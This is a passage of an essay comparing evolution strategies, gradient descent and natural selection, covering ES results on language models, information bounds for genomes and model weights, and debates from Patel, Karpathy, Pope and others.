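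Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made much larger populations practical in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the perturbation of each weight matrix from one random column and one random row, so the perturbed copies of the network can share most of their computation. This restriction makes the gradient estimate only slightly less accurate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that it increases the estimate's sampling variance, which is already very large, by 0.098 percent for a square matrix 4,096 weights wide.

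EGGROLL brought RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 35 percent on Countdown, compared with 23 percent for GRPO with the same hardware and time. RWKV-7 uses little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could fit only 64. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model for 12 hours on 32 processors. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 percent on the 2025 problems. They had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory at that size.

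All these models had already been pretrained with gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues also used ES to pretrain a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer, because the ES model also had a different architecture and stored its weights as 8-bit integers.

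### Why thirty copies can be enough

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that applying ES to all of a language model's weights is ineffective and unstable because the population grows far more slowly than the number of weights. It recommends searching a much smaller space that still contains useful directions.

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest model in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) needed the largest population. That model, with 0.5 billion parameters, got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did about as well with 16 copies as with 64.

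Some failures come from how the algorithm handles scores. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that runs with two copies and pass-or-fail rewards collapsed, but recovered when the researchers stopped converting the scores to z-scores. With two copies, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a lead of one correct answer changes the model as much as a lead of a hundred.

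Hoy and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that most sideways movement does no harm to the task. If the reward ignored the weights completely, ES would produce a random walk, and after T rounds the squared distance from the start would average

α²Td/N.

In two models, the measured growth rate was within 4 percent of the value given by this formula. A small part of the movement still improved the reward. After training on Countdown, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO, in a nearly perpendicular direction. But blends of the two final models showed no sharp drop in accuracy. The selected information for the task can therefore be similar even when the weights differ.

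The random walk can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that accuracy on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10 percent from its best value during ES training on Countdown, but stayed stable with GRPO. After Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in a row, its general-knowledge score had fallen by 3.7 points with ES and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions had risen by 2.2 points with ES and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO.

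Dailey and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on small Sudoku puzzles and Countdown. Partway through training, the model kept improving even though all 30 of its randomly perturbed copies scored worse than it did. In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same damage. The differences between the copies' scores still show which directions are better. Averaging keeps the useful direction and reduces the noise in other directions, and the final step is much shorter than the perturbations.

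They tested whether averaging mattered by moving the model a short way toward only the best copy. This improved the model, but less than the full average did. Training with smaller perturbations made much less progress, even though some of the perturbed copies beat the original.

### What carries over to natural selection

Natural selection doesn't calculate slopes, but a population can still move along one. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show this for traits that follow a bell curve:

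rate of change of the average traits = Σ∇F.

Here F is the population's average fitness, ∇F is its slope with respect to the average traits, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. A trait's average doesn't change if the trait has no variation. If two uncorrelated traits affect fitness equally but one has four times the variance, its average changes four times as fast as the other's.

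Natural selection works much like evolution strategies (ES). Both shift the average value of each trait or weight according to how strongly it correlates with success, so a few noisy scores can change many traits or weights at once. The random walk in ES also resembles genetic drift, which weakens as populations grow.

The formula describes an infinite population with constant fitness and no new mutations, so it leaves out drift. Otwinowski and LaMont note that in a standard model with drift, a single genotype with a 1 percent advantage dies out 99 percent of the time, whereas the strict rule in the sine-wave test keeps every improvement. ES also scores each copy on hundreds of problems, usually with the randomness in its answers turned off, while an organism's fitness depends on a single life.

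ES also controls variation better than natural selection does. Each round, it creates new perturbations of a chosen size around a single model, whereas natural selection uses up variation, which mutation and recombination must then restore. DNA mutations are also discrete, and some have large effects, so the small-mutation proof doesn't cover them.

The Sudoku result is the hardest to apply to biological evolution. ES can build its next model from 30 inferior copies because it has an exact record of every perturbation and can subtract the bad ones. Apart from new mutations, an asexual population can only pass on genomes that its members already have. If every offspring were worse than its parent and the parents then died, the population would get worse. Recombination can assemble better genomes from imperfect parents, but only from the variants they carry, so it can't reverse a harmful mutation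 that they all share.

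## Why comparisons of evolution and gradient descent reach opposite verdicts

Researchers can test evolution strategies against gradient descent by changing the optimizer and keeping everything else the same. They can't do this with natural selection and language model training, so they compare whatever numbers they have, such as file size, death rate or the number of training tokens. Either a human genome or a 70-billion-parameter model can rank higher, depending on which number they use.

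### The same pair under each measure

The table assumes 15 trillion pretraining tokens, 4 million tokens per gradient step, and 100 million generations of selection on the genome.

| Quantity | Human genome | 70-billion-parameter model | Larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File size | 6.2 billion bits (measured) | 1.12 trillion bits (measured) | Model, by 180 times |
| Usable capacity | At most about 510 million bits in constrained DNA (bounded) | 140 to 250 billion bits (measured, but only in small models) | Model, probably by more than 270 times |
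| Selected information | At most 6.2 billion bits (bounded) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transmitted information, pretraining | At most 6.2 billion bits (bounded) | At most 740 billion bits (bounded) | Unknown |
| Transmitted information, a million pass-or-fail episodes | At most 6.2 billion bits (bounded) | At most 1 million bits (bounded) | Unknown |
| Rate per step | At most 1 to 600 bits per generation, depending on the theory (bounded) | At most 300,000 bits per pretraining step, or 1 bit per episode (bounded) | Depends on the step |

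The model has the larger figure in both storage rows, although "usable capacity" means something different in each column. For the model, it is how much information training could store in the weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results of Allen-Zhu and Li and Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 70-billion-parameter model should have room for ten times that. For the genome, usable capacity is an upper limit on the information that selection now protects, at two bits per base. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* makes the same calculation with slightly lower figures and gets 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. It then explains why the method is unreliable.

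The ranking of genomes and language models becomes uncertain for selected information. At one bit per generation, selection would add 100 million bits to a genome over 100 million generations. At 600 bits per generation, the ceiling that Hledík and colleagues calculated for a population of 10,000, it would add 60 billion. That is almost ten times what a genome can hold, so the genome's capacity becomes the limit instead (assuming a uniform reference distribution). Scherlis and Belrose put a language model with only 31 million parameters at about 1.2 billion bits, which is 12 times the lower genome figure but a fifth of the genome's capacity. Their method probably overestimates the bits, and both genome figures are ceilings, so neither ranking is established.

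The limits on transmitted information for pretraining and the genome are loose too, since they come only from each file's entropy or capacity. The limit for reinforcement learning (RL) is much tighter, because a million pass-or-fail episodes supply at most a million bits, however large the model is. If each generation of selection had transmitted one bit about the environment, the genome would hold a hundred times that limit. Evolution could therefore transmit less information than pretraining but more than RL, even though gradient descent adjusts the same weights in both kinds of training.

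The last row depends on whether a step means one token or one gradient update. Even one bit per generation is more than the model can retain from an average token, but far less than it could retain from a gradient update of 4 million tokens.

### Bits per token in the weights and in the context

Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, put a number on how little a language model keeps of what it reads. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, was part of OpenAI in its early days. Patel's example was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which he said stores about 0.07 bits per token. To get that number, one has to divide the size of the whole file by the number of tokens:

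70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens = 0.075 bits per token.

Patel compared this with the model's context cache, the numbers it stores for each token of the current conversation so that it can refer back to them. The cache grows by about 320 kilobytes (2.6 million bits) per token, which is 35 million times as much. He wondered whether this difference helps explain why models seem most intelligent when they work through a problem in their context.

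Both figures are storage capacities. Rounding the weights to 8 bits without changing the cache would double the ratio to 70 million, even though Allen-Zhu and Li found that this rounding loses almost no knowledge.

The cache also contains far less than 2.6 million bits of information about each token, since ordinary text carries only about 3 bits per token by the estimate in Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI. The whole cache can be recomputed from the weights and the text, so it can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. If the cache preserves all 3 bits, and the weights are filled to a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, or 0.017 bits per token, the ratio is about 180 rather than 35 million.

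Karpathy's reply doesn't depend on the bigger number. He called what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection" and compared the context to working memory. He said a model asked about a book from its training data gives a roughly correct answer, but does much better with the chapter in its context. The arithmetic supports his description, because even if every bit of the file recorded something about the training text, the weights would keep only about 2.5 percent of the 3 bits per token. That is an average, so they could still store a widely repeated fact perfectly.

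The remaining factor of roughly 200,000 comes from how the cache lays out its contents. The cache stores the results of calculations that the model would otherwise have to repeat. Storing them may well help the model reason, as Patel suspected, but it adds no information about the text.

### What fits in a genome

In the same interview, Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution". He argued that evolution must have some way of encoding a working brain in DNA, because a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes. He saw pretraining as the practical substitute, since it also gives a system built-in knowledge before it learns from experience. Patel objected that the information for every synapse, or connection between neurons, can't fit in three gigabytes of DNA. The real capacity is 775 megabytes, which strengthens his point. Patel thought evolution had instead produced an algorithm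 for learning within a lifetime, and Karpathy largely agreed.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues give the numbers behind this objection in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold two thousand times that much. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and listing its connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times the capacity of the human genome.

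The genome therefore can't list the connections one by one, but it doesn't have to if they follow rules. To see how far rules can go, Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a second network, with about 2,000 weights, to generate the first. Given labels for any two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The large network it generated recognized 94 percent of digits before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for one trained in the ordinary way. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so it depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their typical sizes.

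Gradient descent trained both networks, so this experiment doesn't show that natural selection would find such rules. The rules were also narrow. A network that started with the generated weights for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. On harder problems, though, compression helped learning carry over.

A genome can also leave out information that the environment reliably supplies. In a hypothetical example from one forum post, genes make children pay attention when their parents show them pictures of bears. If parents always show them such pictures, every child learns the concept of a bear, even though a full description of a bear would take far more bits than the genes do. Much of the information then comes from the environment, but evolution has still determined the result.

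Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that AI training should resemble learning in a brain more than it resembles evolution, because the genome has very few parameters compared with even today's networks. In Pope's view, experience with larger and smaller networks suggests that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns.

The comparison depends on what counts as a parameter. If each DNA letter is one, the genome has 3.1 billion, more than some language models that researchers have trained with evolution strategies. The 70-billion-parameter model then has 23 times as many parameters as the genome, although its file is 180 times as large. Measured by storage, the genome is equivalent to about 390 million 16-bit weights. A reader of Jacob Buckman, who also writes about this analogy, questioned whether a model's parameter count means much either. AI developers use fully connected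 layers because they run efficiently on available hardware, so the part of a model that matters could be much smaller than the whole.

File size can't be used to measure how much optimization evolution or gradient descent has done, since an untrained model has the same number of parameters as a trained one. Pope may still be right that a system with more adjustable parts learns differently.

Karpathy also guessed that a model with a billion parameters could eventually hold what he calls a cognitive core, the ability to think without memorized facts. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the core would contain at most 2 to 3.6 billion bits. That amount would fit in the genome, but it is at least four times the limit for constrained DNA. If he is right about the size, most of the difference between the two files could be memorized knowledge.

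### Whether evolution explains why people need so little data

Dwarkesh Patel writes in a later essay on data that a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to about a million times as many. People often explain this gap by saying that evolution was our pretraining. Patel disagrees, again pointing to the size of the genome. He thinks evolution instead found good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and good loss functions.

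These numbers count raw input. At 3 bits per token, a person's language input is 600 million bits, and 200 trillion tokens are 600 trillion bits. Adding all 6.2 billion bits of the genome to the human total still leaves it nearly 90,000 times smaller, so evolution can't have stored an equal amount of data in the genome.

But a model can't store all 600 trillion bits of its input either. Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could store 18 trillion bits, or 3 percent of their input. A smaller number of bits that shape how a brain learns might replace much of what a model has to read, and comparing totals can't rule this out.

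Some people try to close the gap by counting everything a child sees and hears. Gwern replies in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that this raw bitrate means little because most of the input is redundant. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives many nearly identical images. Patel adds that blind or deaf people miss much of this input without any loss of general intelligence.

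His stronger argument doesn't depend on the genome. Someone who has finished school doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs a lot of expert data for each new skill. If evolution had only given people a head start, models that had caught up should learn new skills about as efficiently as people do.

### Learning within a lifetime and culture

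In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope compares evolution with learning within a single lifetime. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesis that AI abilities will suddenly start growing much faster than training had been improving them, as human abilities once outpaced biological evolution. Pope argues that this happened in humans because culture let people pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated from one generation to the next. Before that, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died.

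Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one.

This counts updates, which could carry very different amounts of information. Converting them to bits tests how robust the conclusion is. If selection added 600 bits per generation, culture would match it if each of the 120,000 updates people pass on carried 0.005 bits. If selection added only one bit, each update would need to carry less than 0.00001 bits. A population also contains many people who don't all learn the same things, so culture's total could be higher. The factor of 100,000 has no firm basis, but it is hard to choose plausible numbers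 that make genes faster than human culture.

Pope also writes that the brain's learning received billions of times more optimization power than evolution. This figure also counts updates rather than measuring how improbable the results were. If a thousand foals each learn to avoid the same dangerous path, the number of updates is a thousand times higher than for one foal, but they all learn the same small thing.

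A reply to the essay disputes its account of the past by pointing out that animals had ways to pass on more than genes long before humans existed. Parents teach their young, offspring imitate adults, and beavers inherit dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees the same action. The reply takes this as evidence that a large channel for copying behavior already existed. If passing on more knowledge would have been so useful, it is odd that evolution did not use this channel to do it.

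It suggests instead that culture was a new search process, in which ideas spread, changed and competed across many brains. In its imaginary example, our ancestors can gain a 50 percent fitness advantage by reciting a spell that takes 128 bits to write down. They have more than enough capacity to pass on 128 bits, but nobody has found the right ones. The new search process would then explain sudden progress without any increase in how much each generation can transmit.

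One commenter defended a weaker version of Pope's claim. A beaver dam may outlast its builder, but young beavers don't improve on the design, and an animal that imitates an action doesn't learn why the action works. On this view, the important change was that knowledge began to build on earlier knowledge.

This doesn't affect the comparison of speeds, but it does affect Pope's conclusion that evolution has no bearing at all on forecasts of AI, because that conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human jump. Pope's narrower point is easier to defend: after each small change to a training method, developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then discard the results, so there is no equally large amount of discarded learning for AI to start using.

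### A day of programming against a generation of selection

In an online discussion of evolution's speed, one participant claimed that evolution performs only a few bits of selection per generation, and that a person could easily do far more in a day. Someone else countered that if only one organism in 2ⁿ reaches maturity, survival alone provides n bits of selection, and competition among sperm or between males could add more.

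The first participant then added up generous estimates. Losing half of all children contributes 1 bit, picking the best of 100 million sperm contributes 26.5, and extreme differences in how many children men have might add 10. Doubling the total to allow for anything missing gives 75 bits. A programmer can write 1,000 lines of code in a day, and each line probably contains more than 75 bits, so the programmer produces at least a thousand times as much information.

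This calculation compares different quantities. The 75 bits for evolution measure selection pressure, which Hledík and colleagues call the cost of selection, while the 75,000 bits for the programmer measure the length of a text. A line of code is improbable if its characters are chosen at random, but much less improbable given what programmers usually write.

Newer theory doesn't overturn the claim for a species like ours. With a population of 10,000 and 1 bit of selection per generation, the ceiling is 20,000 bits for the whole population, which is less than 75,000. For a population of a million insects, the ceiling is 2 million bits. Strong selection falls well short of these ceilings, so they show only that the claim requires a small population or inefficient selection.

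The best rebuttal was that evolution tests whether a complex organism can survive and reproduce in a complex environment, whereas a programmer can't get 75 bits of selection for intelligence by spending a day choosing among designs for a mind, because testing even one design would take too long. The first participant agreed that this was an important difference. The original claim is reasonable for goals that a programmer can check quickly, but it doesn't show that a thousand lines of code are a greater achievement than a generation of evolution.

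A similar issue arises with reinforcement learning (RL). Karpathy compares it to sucking supervision through a straw, because every step is rewarded or punished based on a single outcome at the end, including the wrong turns in an attempt that happened to succeed. Beren accepts that the feedback is sparse but notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, in which pretraining would achieve almost nothing. According to Beren, RL also works better than training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts, even though that gives much denser feedback on the same text.

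Dwarkesh Patel argues that the bits from RL are valuable partly because internet text rarely shows how a model with its peculiar strengths can notice and correct its mistakes, even when the text contains instructions for the task.

### Totals and rates

The website If Anyone Builds It favors gradient descent based on a rate per generation, while Lloyd and Reilly favor evolution based on a total over the whole history of life. They could therefore disagree even if they counted the same kind of bit. For example, a process that gains one bit per generation for 100 million generations gains more bits in total than one that gains a million bits in an afternoon and then stops.

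An average rate also depends on how long training runs. If developers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on twice as many tokens, Patel's figure of 0.075 bits per token would fall by half, even though the model would probably improve. Ord also divided stored bits by training tokens and got about 3 bits per token for GPT-4. That is 40 times Patel's figure, but none of the difference reflects what the models learned. A factor of 1.9 comes from storage, because Ord assumed roughly 30 bits per parameter and Patel's figure implies 16. The remaining factor of 21 comes from the amount of training data, because Llama 3 was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter and Ord assumed 10 for GPT-4.

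Evolution's average number of bits per generation can fall in the same way. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky suggested that our ancestors reached their maximum complexity within 100 million generations of the first multicellular life, and that evolution has since replaced old adaptations with new ones instead of accumulating more. The essay's specific limit turned out to be wrong, but if there was such a plateau, the average has been falling since it began. Selection need not have weakened, because keeping a genome intact also takes selection, which a count of net gains leaves out.

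Rates per unit of time are easier to rank than rates per step. A gain of 600 bits in a 20-year generation is 30 bits a year, so a three-month training run would match that rate by retaining about 8 bits. If generations lasted one year, it would need to retain 150. A model that learns to write grammatical English has almost certainly retained more than that. Gradient descent therefore gains information faster per year under any plausible count of what each process retains, but it hasn't necessarily accumulated more in total.

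### One lineage or a whole population

The ceiling of 600 bits per generation applies to a whole population, not to a single genome. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* suggests that groups of organisms may hold substantially more information about how to survive than any individual, because their members can differ and cooperate. Comparing a population with one weight file therefore counts the information held across all the population's members against that held in a single network.

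Adding up the information in different species causes the opposite problem, because what they inherited from shared ancestors is counted more than once. Suppose two species share 90 million generations of ancestors and then evolve separately for 10 million. At one bit per generation, each genome has gained 100 million bits. Adding the two gives 200 million, but the total is only 110 million because the first 90 million bits are shared. The same applies to two chatbots made from one pretrained model.

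Population size can determine whether evolution or pretraining provides more raw feedback. At about 2.5 bits per offspring count, a population of 10,000 produces about 2.5 trillion bits over 100 million generations. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, at 3 bits per token, provides about 45 trillion. With a population of one million, evolution's total rises to 250 trillion. Most of this feedback is luck or noise, so neither total measures how much information the genome or the weights retained.

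Training also has an equivalent of a population, which is all the trial runs in which developers compared architectures and settings. Those runs shaped the final model but aren't counted in its training tokens. Pope doubts that all the trial runs for GPT-4 together used as much computing power as the final run. The report on GPT-4 describes predicting some of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. If this is typical, a single training run represents the total effort in AI better than a single lineage does in evolution.

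### The genome or the grown brain

People also disagree about which biological object corresponds to the weights. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* matches them to the genome, because evolution and pretraining both slowly compress a vast amount of experience into a lasting record. What a model picks up from its context then corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. Dwarkesh Patel matches the weights to the brain's connections, because he thinks these hold what people learn, while evolution supplied the learning rules. Buckman acknowledges that the genome is smaller than today's weight files, which counts against his analogy. But the brain isn't a close match in size either. If describing the wiring of the human cortex takes 10¹⁵ bits, a 70-billion-parameter model's file is 180 times as large as the genome and about 1/900 as large as that description.
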